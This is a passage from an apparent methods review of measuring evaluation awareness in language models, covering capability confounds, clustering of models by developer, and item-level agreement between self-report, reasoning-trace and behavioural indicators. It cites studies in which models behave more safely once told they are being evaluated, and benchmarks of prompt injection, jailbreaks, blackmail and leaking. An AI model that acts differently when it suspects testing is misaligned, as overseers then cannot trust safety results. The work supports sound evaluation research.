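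Kearns instead sees this factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, as mainly a proxy for size. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. However, the S-shaped relationship alone already gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore split because the curve's shape changed, which weakens the case that it was mainly a proxy for size.

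Kearns also tested how well each approach predicts new results. The test estimated the models' abilities for each of the 19 tasks from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and applied it to the top 20%. The mean squared error averaged 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for latent factors in the preferred model. Size did worst on every task. The difference between the other two was not statistically significant, so the results favour benchmark-based measures over size but do not show which of the two is better.

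In principle, latent factors are better than principal components, which assume that benchmarks contain no measurement error. If a benchmark's odd answer format lowers some models' scores, a principal component treats the loss as lower capability, whereas a factor model can attribute it to that benchmark alone. But a factor model needs far more models than most studies of evaluation awareness include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* used 18 models and five measures and found no factor that a standard test would retain. A practical compromise is to estimate the factor from a large public leaderboard and then score the study's own models on that factor.

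Adding more benchmarks also makes a simple composite more reliable. If k benchmarks have an average correlation of r and share only the relevant capability, the reliability of their average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.675, as in *Safetywashing*, two benchmarks give a reliability of 0.81 and twelve give 0.96. The false partial correlation in the running example would fall from 0.20 to 0.05. The benchmarks should cover different skills, because an average of twelve knowledge tests could be reliable but still miss the ability to work through a task with tools.

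The benchmarks should be run under the same conditions for every model. When the audit's researchers used developer-reported scores, MMLU's loading on the first principal component of their data was only 0.42. It rose to 0.74 after they ran MMLU and GPQA themselves with one procedure.

Release date and training compute are most useful as checks. If the partial correlation is similar whether we adjust for a composite, compute or date, it is less likely to result from the flaws of any one of them. But the three share some limitations. Newer models' training data may also contain more about AI testing, so adjusting for date could remove a direct cause of awareness that is unrelated to general capability.

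### The audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* uses methods that suit the problem well, although it does not measure evaluation awareness. The researchers ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The researchers averaged standardized MMLU and GPQA scores to form a capability composite.

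Correlations across a small sample of models can be misleading. Across 18 models, how often a model recognised harmless records in R-Judge was almost uncorrelated with its performance on AgentHarm (+0.02). Across the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. By Fisher's approximation, the interval for that earlier result was about −0.94 to 0.22, which includes zero. In the audit's random draws of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated.

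They then compared three of the benchmarks with outcomes from separate tests. Task success was measured on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Avoiding misconduct was the share of decisions in fictional scenarios in which the model did not blackmail anyone or leak information. Resisting jailbreaks meant responding safely to forbidden requests in three formats designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The first row below shows raw correlations with the composite, and the other rows show partial correlations that adjust for the composite.

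| Measure | Task success | Avoiding misconduct | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite, raw | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, resistance to hidden instructions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks not completed | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance was clearly distinguishable from chance. When the researchers shuffled the jailbreak residuals among the 19 models 99,999 times, about one shuffle in 2,000 produced a correlation this strong. Resampling developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for the correlation.

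Capability was unlikely to explain this correlation because the composite had almost no relationship with jailbreak resistance, so the result is a weaker test of the adjustment than it first appears. The more obvious explanation is that both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. A shared method could also contribute, since OpenAI models graded both tests. However, replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate that Google's Gemini had graded lowered the partial correlation only to 0.67, which makes a grader effect less likely.

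The result depended more on two models that had no valid AgentHarm result. The researchers tried every combination of possible scores for these models in steps of 0.01, and the partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But when both models were given a safety score of 0.90, the developer-based interval widened to [−0.22, 0.90], which includes zero. Studies of reasoning traces could use the same check for closed models whose reasoning is hidden.

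The other adjusted correlations are inconclusive. With 18 models, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. A study would need about 48 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 after adjusting for one covariate. The failure to find a link between safety scores and task success therefore does not show that there is none, as the researchers point out.

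The choice of score also changed the results. Across the same 18 models, R-Judge's partial correlation with avoiding misconduct was 0.41 when the score was the share of harmless records recognised, and −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records recognised. Neither was statistically significant. R-Judge's official score, which combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label, has a flaw that rates of evaluation awareness share. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models, even though those five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

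The researchers wrote down hypotheses and rules before each stage but call all their analyses exploratory, because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. One rule was to stop pursuing the link between R-Judge and avoiding misconduct if the estimate fell below 0.30. The estimate dropped from 0.41 with 18 models to 0.23 with 25, and they collected no more R-Judge data.

### Models from the same developer

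Fisher's approximation treats each model as an independent observation. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and rules about what to refuse, so they tend to depart from the general trend in the same direction. If five Claude models all comment on tests more than their capability predicts, the cause may be a single decision at Anthropic.

The loss of information depends on how similar these models are. Suppose each developer contributes m models to a sample of n. Let c_A and c_B be the correlations between residuals of models from the same developer, for indicators A and B. If the two indicators are unrelated, their correlation varies by chance as much as it would with

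n / (1 + (m − 1) × c_A × c_B)

independent models. For 15 models from five developers, with both correlations at 0.7, this comes to about 7.6. The 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.28 would widen from −0.29 to 0.71 to roughly −0.63 to 0.87. If the models resemble one another on only one indicator, the product is zero and there is no loss.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how much the correlation between capability and safety can differ between developers. It calculates the correlation separately for each developer with at least four models in an expanded sample of about 40.

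| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding misconduct | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between developers still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding misconduct and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. No single figure is reliable with so few models per developer, but a pooled correlation clearly depends on how many models each developer contributes.

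To allow for this, a researcher can resample developers instead of models. From a sample with eight developers, the researcher draws eight at random, with replacement, and includes all of a developer's models each time it is drawn. The researcher recalculates the partial correlation, repeats the draw many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With eight developers there are only 6,435 possible combinations, few enough to calculate them all, and the audit's researchers used an exhaustive version of the method. For the correlation of 0.72, resampling developers gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, whereas Fisher's approximation would give about 0.38 to 0.89.

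A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was near zero across 18 models, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer the researchers omitted. The larger sample ruled out a strong trade-off in those models, but it did not show that the two scores are unrelated in general.

Resampling widens the interval without changing the estimate, so it does not remove the influence of shared training. Subtracting each developer's average score would remove much of that influence, but it would also remove any real awareness that the developer's models share. For example, two generations of Kimi models remark on testing at high rates, and this pattern would largely disappear from the analysis.

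Even developers are not fully independent of one another. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 on answers from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, so treating the three developers as separate groups overstates the evidence. Where training sources are public, researchers can group models trained on one another's answers before resampling, but they cannot check for this overlap in most closed models.

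## Correlations between indicators measured across models

Nayan and colleagues appear to have run the only study that correlates several measures of evaluation awareness across a large set of models. They tested up to 37 open models from seven families on six measures and computed Spearman's correlation for each of the 15 pairs of measures. Only one correlation was significant, and they conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected traits rather than one. However, most of the 15 pairs do not compare one of the three indicators with another, and none includes the reasoning-trace indicator.

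### What the six measures capture

| Measure | What the score reflects | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting test transcripts | AUROC on 500 chat transcripts | Self-report |
| Spotting tests with format controlled | AUROC on 5,733 prompts whose format does not reveal the answer | Self-report |
| Response to framing | Change in compliance when the framing of a harmful request changes | Behavioural |
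| Probe | AUROC of the best layer's activations | None |
| Response to rewriting | Change in accuracy at recognising tests when the prompts are reworded | None (stability of self-report) |
| Response to a notice | Change in AUROC when the system prompt mentions testing | None (stability of self-report) |

The paper's discussion of the correlations covers the first five measures. The sixth is probably the system-prompt experiment, which included 35 models.

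The last two measures show how easily a model's judgement changes, not how good that judgement is. A model may have stable accuracy because it recognises tests reliably or because it gives the same answer to nearly every question. The Qwen3 models' accuracy barely changed under three kinds of rewrite, which fits either explanation.

Of the 15 pairs, 12 involve a probe or a stability score, and one compares the two self-report scores with each other. Only the remaining two compare different indicators, each pairing a self-report score with the response to framing. One of these two is the only significant correlation among the 15, so the headline figure of one in 15 understates how often the indicators were related.

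Nayan and colleagues searched reasoning traces for signs of awareness in only one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They found such signs in 3.9% of traces when the prompt presented a task as hypothetical and in 1.7% when it presented the task as real.

### Separating the format of a test from its purpose

The two self-report scores should agree if both measure recognition of tests, but their correlation was −0.18. The format-controlled score comes from a dataset by Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format:

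| | Purpose: evaluation | Purpose: real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from standard benchmarks | Real user requests that a model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset | Real user requests |

Devbunova built the dataset to test probes. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real requests, classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as evaluations, but classified none of the casual evaluation prompts that way. It had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Training on all four groups reduced the error on the rewritten requests to 7.2%.

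Many of the models Nayan and colleagues tested made the same mistake when asked directly. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from an AUROC of 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508 on the controlled prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The best score on the controlled prompts was only 0.622, from a model with one billion parameters.

These low scores may reflect the labels as much as the models. The opening line of a dialogue contains neither the test question nor the answer options, so a model has little reason to call it an evaluation. Real users also rarely phrase requests as multiple-choice questions, so it is reasonable for a model to guess that a request rewritten that way is a test. Devbunova acknowledges that some prompts are only proxies for the categories they represent. The correlation of −0.18 is good evidence that the transcript score depends partly on format, but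 weak evidence that recognizing tests consists of several separate abilities.

### What the null results rule out

With 32 to 36 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, the threshold rises to about 0.49. Even without the correction, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually not reach significance in a sample of this size, so a non-significant result is consistent with anything from no relationship to a moderate one.

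By Fisher's approximation, the correlation of −0.18 between the two self-report scores has a 95% interval of about −0.50 to 0.18. The correlation between transcript spotting and the probe was −0.11, with an interval of about −0.44 to 0.24. Both intervals are compatible with weak positive agreement but not with strong agreement.

Noise in the scores could hide some agreement, but probably not much. Thirteen of the 37 models did not perform significantly better than chance on the transcripts, so their order is largely random. However, an AUROC from 500 transcripts has a standard error of about 0.025. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.065, which is plausible given their range, sampling error would lower a correlation by less than 10%. The format-controlled scores come from far more prompts and range from 0.329 to 0.622. A score of 0.329 is too far below 0.5 to be noise, and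 means that the model tended to rank real requests as more test-like than the supposed evaluations.

The null results are also evidence against the view that general capability makes every measure agree. If two scores each had a loading of 0.7 on capability, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.49, well above the upper limit of both intervals. Such agreement should also have been more likely in this sample, because the models range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and include both base models and versions trained to follow instructions. Capability may still drive one of the scores, but it cannot strongly drive both scores in either pair in the same direction.

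The highest probe score, 0.860, belongs to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, although models of that size were near chance at spotting evaluation transcripts. Qwen3-14B was the best at spotting them but had one of the lower probe scores, 0.684 without its reasoning mode. This pattern differs from the steady rise with model size reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*.

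Heidari and colleagues say that probe scores and remarks about testing agree on average, meaning that all six of their models showed some of each and that both measures rose after supervised fine-tuning. They do not report a correlation across models.

The correlations do not establish how many traits there are. Nayan and colleagues list three traits: the signal in the activations, the ability to spot tests, and how easily rewording changes that ability. In their conclusion, they replace the last with sensitivity to framing, the one measure that correlates strongly with spotting tests. They report no factor analysis, and a matrix with one strong correlation among six measures would suggest about five dimensions rather than three.

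Nayan and colleagues also state that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently, but their strongest result is a correlation between recognising tests and changing behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim of independence.

### The link between spotting tests and steady behaviour

Models that were better at spotting test transcripts changed their compliance with harmful requests less when the framing changed. The correlation was −0.79 overall, −0.77 after adjusting for the logarithm of parameter count, and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Nayan and colleagues interpret this as a link between awareness and safety. As indicators of awareness, however, the two measures disagree, because models with higher self-report scores tended to have smaller behavioural shifts.

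This reading assumes that a high framing score means a large change in either direction, but the paper does not define the score for each model. Telling Qwen2-7B that a situation was hypothetical raised its compliance by 30.1 percentage points, while notices about grading or real use lowered some models' compliance by up to 44.3 points. If the score averages signed changes, the correlation of −0.79 could mean that models good at spotting tests became more cautious than others, and the two measures would then agree.

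It is also unclear which grader to use. Of the 140 changes in compliance, 21 were significant when a language model graded the answers, but only one was when a keyword search graded them.

Chance is unlikely to explain this correlation. If no measures were related, fifteen tests at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false positives on average, but this result's p-value is below 0.001, which is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0033. The 35 models in the system-prompt experiment are not all independent, because five Qwen3 models are counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. However, a correlation of −0.79 would be significant at the 0.1% level even with only 15 independent models.

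One possible cause is a floor effect. A model that complies with 5% of harmful requests in their original wording can drop by at most five points when told that a grader is watching, while one that complies with 50% can drop by up to 50. Safety training lowers the starting rate, and it usually comes with the instruction tuning that improves transcript spotting. The correlation among instruction-tuned models does not rule this out, because those models also differ in how much safety training they received. Adjusting for each model's original compliance rate would test this explanation, but the paper does not report doing so.

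Recognition of the test items could also produce the negative correlation. The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a published benchmark, and a model that recognises them as test items in every framing would probably behave the same whether or not a notice mentions grading. A less perceptive model might depend on the notice to recognise the test. In that case, a smaller shift in behaviour would indicate more awareness. Measuring the behavioural indicator therefore requires a baseline that looks like real use even to the most perceptive model.

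### Why parameter count is a weak control

General capability could explain the correlation if stronger models respond more consistently to different framings, as the two Llama models in Burnat and Davidson's pilot did. Adjusting for parameter count changes the correlation from −0.79 to −0.77, which seems to count against this explanation, but only to the extent that parameter count measures capability.

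The study's results suggest that parameter count is a poor measure of the relevant capability. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the transcript AUROC by about 0.07. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, as much as a 5- to 270-fold increase in parameters. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same number of parameters, so adjusting for size treats them as equally capable.

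Parameter count also doesn't reflect differences between generations of models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced a measure of ability per parameter and found that it grows exponentially. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for reasoning benchmarks. At that rate, Qwen3 models, released about ten months after Qwen2, would perform like Qwen2 models with about seven times as many parameters.

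But the same paper found that, across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models had no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. Parameter count may therefore be an adequate control if spotting tests depends on memorized benchmarks, but a poor one if it depends on reasoning about a transcript.

Suppose that capability is the only cause of the −0.79 correlation, with loadings of 0.89 and −0.89, and that size explains 47% of the variance in capability, as it did for the dominant factor in Kearns's sample. Adjusting for size would then leave a correlation of −0.67. For the adjusted correlation to be −0.77, size would have to explain only about a tenth of that variance. That seems low even for a sample that mixes generations and training methods, so the adjustment is some evidence against capability as the only cause. Adjusting for a benchmark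 composite instead of size would be a better test.

### Remarks about testing and safer answers

Li and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. The self-report scores above measure the ability. The reasoning trace comes closer to measuring the propensity, and one study allows a comparison between the trace and behaviour across models.

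*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models on 313 forbidden requests, each combined with a role-play attack meant to bypass their safeguards. In one condition, the system prompt gave no information about testing. In another, it announced a formal evaluation and described its theme, metrics and possible consequences. Models without a built-in reasoning mode were asked to write out their reasoning before answering. A grader model recorded how often the reasoning mentioned being evaluated and how often the answer was safe.

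| Model | Remarks, no notice | Remarks, with notice | Safe answers, no notice | Safe answers, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9% | 59% | 72% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 0% | 74% | 3% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 94% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 80% | 1% | 34% |

Across all 17 models, the published rates show that larger increases in remarks about evaluation went with larger increases in safety, with a rank correlation of 0.91 and a partial correlation of 0.74 after adjusting for parameter count. But the system prompt had just announced an evaluation, so the remarks were not spontaneous. A model that uses its system prompt well will tend both to mention the evaluation and to behave accordingly, so the agreement may largely reflect how well models use the information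 they receive.

A fairer comparison uses the remarks that models made without the notice. The rate of these remarks has a rank correlation of 0.59 with the increase in safe answers once the notice was added. Both measures rise with model size, and adjusting for parameter count lowers the correlation to 0.33 (95% interval about −0.20 to 0.71). The reasoning-trace and behavioural indicators seem to agree somewhat, but size could account for much of the agreement.

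The spontaneous rates are also imprecise. Fourteen of the 17 are 3% or lower, while the grader disagreed with human labels on 5% of a sample of 400 traces. Fan and colleagues report how the effects vary with model size, but they do not adjust the relationship between remarks and safety for general capability or reasoning length.

Models that often mention being evaluated do not always behave safely. In another condition, the models had access to records of their five most recent evaluations. Mistral Large mentioned an evaluation in 97% of cases and answered safely in 92%. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one in 92% of cases but answered safely in only 7%.

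*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites the Goodfire and UK AI Security Institute study, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, as linking spontaneous remarks about being evaluated to higher measured safety, and as finding fewer refusals after changes to the written reasoning. Such an experiment can show that these remarks affect behaviour within a model, but not that models which make more of them are safer than others, because those models also differ in training and ability.

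Remarks and refusals can also rise together without one causing the other. In the neuron-level study, suppressing neurons associated with such remarks in QwQ-32B also reduced refusals, but the missing remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the reduction. About half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. If models differ in how strongly they develop such neurons, the two indicators could correlate across models even if the remarks had little effect on refusals.

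A single rate of remarks also combines suspicions that may have opposite effects. Zhuang and Aranguri compared Qwen3-32B traces that described the user as testing the model's ability to follow instructions with traces that described the user as testing its limits. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first group. Two models with the same overall rate could therefore behave differently, and the correlation between remarks and safety across models would depend on which suspicion each model expresses more often.

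## Agreement between indicators from prompt to prompt

If recognizing a test shapes both a model's answers and its reasoning, the model should mention testing on the same prompts that it labels as tests. Item-level agreement, the correlation across prompts within one model, tests this directly, whereas a correlation across models cannot show it.

### Why the two levels can disagree

Suppose three models each respond to the same 200 items. They answer "test" on 30%, 60% and 90% of the items, and they mention testing in 5%, 15% and 25% of their reasoning traces. Within each model, whether it answers "test" on an item is independent of whether it mentions testing in its reasoning on that item.

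| Model | Items labelled "test" | Items with a remark | Items with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 120 | 30 | 18 |
| C | 180 | 50 | 45 |
| All three | 360 | 90 | 66 |

Model B, for example, makes a remark on 15% of the items it labels "test" (18 of 120) and on 15% of the others (12 of 80), so its label for an item doesn't predict whether its reasoning on that item contains a remark. The same is true of A and C. Yet across the models, the correlation between the rate of "test" labels and the rate of remarks is exactly 1.

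When all 600 responses are pooled, remarks occur on 18.3% of the items labelled "test" and on 10% of the others, a correlation of about 0.11. A significance test that treated the responses as independent would give a p-value of about 0.005. The correlation exists only because model C often makes remarks and often labels items "test", while model A rarely does either.

The pooled figure follows from a simple split. When each model has the same number of items, the total covariance between two indicators is the covariance between the models' averages plus the average covariance within models. Here the between-model part is 0.02 and the within-model part is zero. In terms of correlations, the rule is

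r_pooled = r_between × √(s_A × s_B) + r_within × √((1 − s_A)(1 − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the shares of each indicator's variance that lie between models. These shares are 25% for the answers and about 5% for the remarks, so the pooled correlation is 1 × √(0.25 × 0.052), or 0.11. If the two indicators correlated at −0.1 within every model, the pooled correlation would still be positive, at 0.03.

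Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013) show in *Elliptical Insights* that the correlation between group averages does not determine the correlation among individuals within each group. They simulated five groups whose averages correlate at about 0.95, and could set the correlation within every group to either 0.87 or −0.87 without changing those averages.

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. The classic example is William Robinson's 1950 analysis of literacy and immigration in the 1930 US census. Friendly and colleagues recount that states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, with a correlation of 0.526, while among individuals the correlation was −0.118. Immigrants were somewhat less likely to be literate, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

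The opposite mistake, the atomistic fallacy, is to infer the relationship between groups from the relationship within them. For example, every model might make its remarks on exactly the prompts it is most inclined to call tests. But if developers' training choices determine how often each model makes remarks overall, the models that remark most could still be no better than others at identifying tests when asked.

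### What capability cannot explain

General capability does not vary within one model, so differences in capability between models cannot explain why indicators agree from prompt to prompt within that model. The same reasoning rules out parameter count, release date and developer.

Capability can still affect how strongly the indicators agree from prompt to prompt. A strong model may notice subtle cues and use them in both its answers and its reasoning, while a weak model's answers and reasoning may vary at random. Trace length and the tendency to agree with the questioner can also vary between prompts, so either could cause the indicators to agree within a model.

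Any feature that varies between prompts and affects both indicators can make them correlate within a model, as capability does across models. One such feature is whether the item is a test. Suppose a model labels 60% of test items and 10% of real items as tests, and makes remarks on 15% of test items and 2% of real ones. In a set with equal numbers of test and real items, the two indicators correlate at 0.12 even if they are unrelated within each group.

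That correlation shows that both indicators distinguish tests from real use, but they may rely on different features of the prompts. For example, the answers might depend on the presence of multiple-choice options, while the remarks might depend on whether a request is suspiciously harmful. Calculating the correlation separately for tests and for real requests shows whether the indicators also agree about which tests are recognisable and which real requests look staged.

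### Format and topic

Format can produce agreement in the same way. Suppose half the items are multiple-choice and half are free-form. A model labels 90% of the multiple-choice items as tests and remarks on being tested in 20% of them. For the free-form items, the rates are 30% and 2%. Even if the two indicators are independent within each format, they correlate at 0.18 across all the items.

Real models can respond strongly to layout. Devbunova's probe misclassified user requests as evaluations when they were in benchmark format. It flagged almost none when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone but left free-form, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style. Length probably doesn't explain this, because the user requests and benchmark questions used to train the probe had matching lengths. The experiment covered only one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

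Nayan and colleagues found the same pattern in self-report. Gemma 2 9B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly identified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format, but almost none of the real requests in that format. If such a model also tends to mention testing when a prompt has answer options, its two indicators will agree on most items whether or not it considers the prompt's purpose.

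Layout can be good evidence of a test, so this agreement is not necessarily spurious. Removing the effect of format would also remove any recognition of tests from their layout. It is useful to compare the correlation across all items with the correlation within one format. If the indicators still agree within a format, they share more than a response to layout.

A prompt's topic can raise one measure of awareness and lower another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares a marker that a fine-tuned model was trained to use for "I am being tested" with remarks about being tested in the original model's reasoning, on 3,176 prompts from 16 datasets. Kendall's tau-b, which equals the ordinary correlation when both measures are yes or no, was 0.26 for remarks of any kind, 0.42 for remarks that the prompt looks like a test question, and −0.09 for remarks about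 the user's intention to test the model. Remarks about intention appeared mostly on safety benchmarks, where the marker was rare.

Much of the 0.42 correlation probably reflects differences between datasets. The marker appeared on nearly every question from MMLU and TruthfulQA, two question-answering benchmarks, and the base model often remarked that those questions looked like tests. Across the 16 datasets, the published rates for the two measures correlate at 0.93. If each dataset supplied about the same number of prompts, these differences alone would produce a prompt-level correlation of about 0.35, even if the measures did not agree within any dataset. The two measures also come from different models, so even the remaining correlation does not measure prompt-by-prompt agreement within one model.

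### Easy and difficult items

Items also differ in difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) studied how much difficulty contributes to agreement between models. They examined whether language models give the same answers more often than they should, not whether awareness indicators agree, but the statistical problem is the same.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If every question were equally hard for them and their answers were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while on the other half each is right 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, but they agree on 76% of questions, even though neither model influences the other.

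Jo and colleagues tested this on 72 models answering 14,042 questions and on 451 models answering 11,994 harder ones. They first calculated how much the models agreed beyond what their accuracy predicted, then repeated the calculation accounting for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

For evaluation awareness, an obvious test is the counterpart of an easy question. A prompt that begins "Question 14 of 200" may lead almost any model to say "yes" when asked whether it is being tested, and many to remark on the test in their reasoning. Task difficulty can also matter, because a hard mathematics problem resembles a benchmark question and leads to longer reasoning, which leaves more room for a remark.

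Adjusting for item difficulty can go too far. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some set of hidden item properties makes the responses independent. With two yes-or-no indicators, four types of item are always enough: those that draw both a "test" answer and a remark, those that draw only the answer, those that draw only the remark, and those that draw neither. Sorting the items this way would leave no agreement within any type, but only because the sorting uses the scores being compared.

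A second experiment shows how this can happen unintentionally. When the researchers estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared to have almost no excess agreement, because questions they all got wrong looked like hard questions. The excess agreement appeared once the researchers added models from other developers. Similarly, if a study of evaluation awareness includes only a few similar models, its estimates of how test-like each item is will also reflect habits those models share.

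It is safer to adjust only for features measured without the indicators, such as format, subject, prompt length, and task difficulty estimated from how often unrelated models solve the item. People's ratings of how test-like a prompt looks are also collected without the indicators, but adjusting for them would remove most of what a model could recognise.

### How unequal rates limit agreement

Two indicators may correlate weakly when one is much more common, even if one depends entirely on the other. Suppose a model mentions testing on 5% of items and answers "test" on 80%. The correlation is highest if the model answers "test" on every item where it mentions testing, so that both occur on 5% of items. If the two were independent, both would occur on 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%, of items. The covariance is therefore at most 0.01, and dividing it by the product of the standard deviations, √(0.05 ×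 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.087, gives a maximum correlation of about 0.11. The correlation is low because the model answers "test" without mentioning testing on the other 75% of items, which count as disagreements.

If p is the lower rate and q the higher one, the largest possible correlation is

r_max = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

The correlation's possible range is not symmetric around zero. With the same two rates, the correlation could be as low as −0.46 if every remark occurred on an item that the model did not label as a test.

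Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels, has an even lower ceiling. It compares the observed share of matching labels with the share expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the best case above, the labels match on 25% of items (5% with both and 20% with neither). The match rate expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 23%. Kappa is therefore at most 0.02 / 0.77, or about 0.03. The table shows the ceilings for a model that mentions testing on 5% of items.

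| Items labelled "test" | Largest correlation | Largest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Rates this unequal occur in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 identified an evaluation in 12.5% of cases when asked afterwards and mentioned one spontaneously in 11.0%. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.5% and 2.3%. If both rates refer to the same cases, the largest possible correlation between the two indicators fell from about 0.93 for Opus 4.5 to about 0.17 for Opus 4.6. Item-level agreement could therefore be lower for Opus 4.6 just because it mentions evaluations spontaneously less often.

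The percentage of matching labels has the opposite flaw of overstating agreement when both labels are rare, because most outputs receive neither. Heidari and colleagues scored the same Qwen3-8B outputs with two sets of grading instructions, which flagged 3.1% and 5.4% of them. The labels matched on 92.3% of outputs, but chance would give 91.8%, so kappa was only 0.06.

Small changes in the data can change kappa sharply when one label dominates. For this reason, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. For the Qwen3-8B labels, AC1 would be about 0.92. Its high value comes from the many outputs that neither set of instructions flagged. A researcher needs kappa or a correlation, reported with its ceiling, to tell whether two indicators pick out the same items.

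Graded scores avoid much of the problem. A self-report score averaged over several questions can rank the items that a model labels "test" from barely to obviously test-like. The researcher can then calculate an AUROC, here the probability that an item with a remark has a higher self-report score than an item without one. In the example with rates of 5% and 80%, yes-or-no answers limit this AUROC to about 0.61, but with graded scores it could reach 1. An odds ratio, which compares the odds of a remark on items labelled "test" with the odds on the others, has no such limit even with yes-or-no answers.

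### Noise in the score of a single item

Averaging over hundreds of items makes a model's overall rate precise, but each item's score is noisy because it depends on only a few runs. Suppose a quarter of the items each have a 20% chance of drawing a remark and the rest have no chance, so the overall rate is 5%. With one run per item, real differences between items account for only 16% of the variance in the scores. A true correlation of 0.60 with a perfectly measured indicator would appear as about 0.24. With 20 runs per item, it would appear as 0.53.

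The behavioural indicator is even harder to measure on single items. It is the difference in behaviour between two versions of a task, so each item must be a matched pair of prompts. In the earlier example, the difference of 0.25 in refusal rates has a standard error of about 0.14, so 20 runs of each version are barely enough to establish that the behaviour changed.

The researcher should score the other indicators as differences too, such as how much more often the model answers "test" to the test-like version, so that the indicators are comparable. A prompt that the model refuses in every run of both versions should count as uninformative, because its score of zero doesn't show whether the model noticed the change.

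### Two self-report questions on the same prompts

It helps to know how well one indicator agrees with itself before asking whether different indicators agree on single items. Some evidence comes from a comparison of black-box methods, which use only a model's input and output text. In it, five models received the opening prompts of 976 transcripts from Needham and colleagues' dataset, about half from benchmarks and half from real use.

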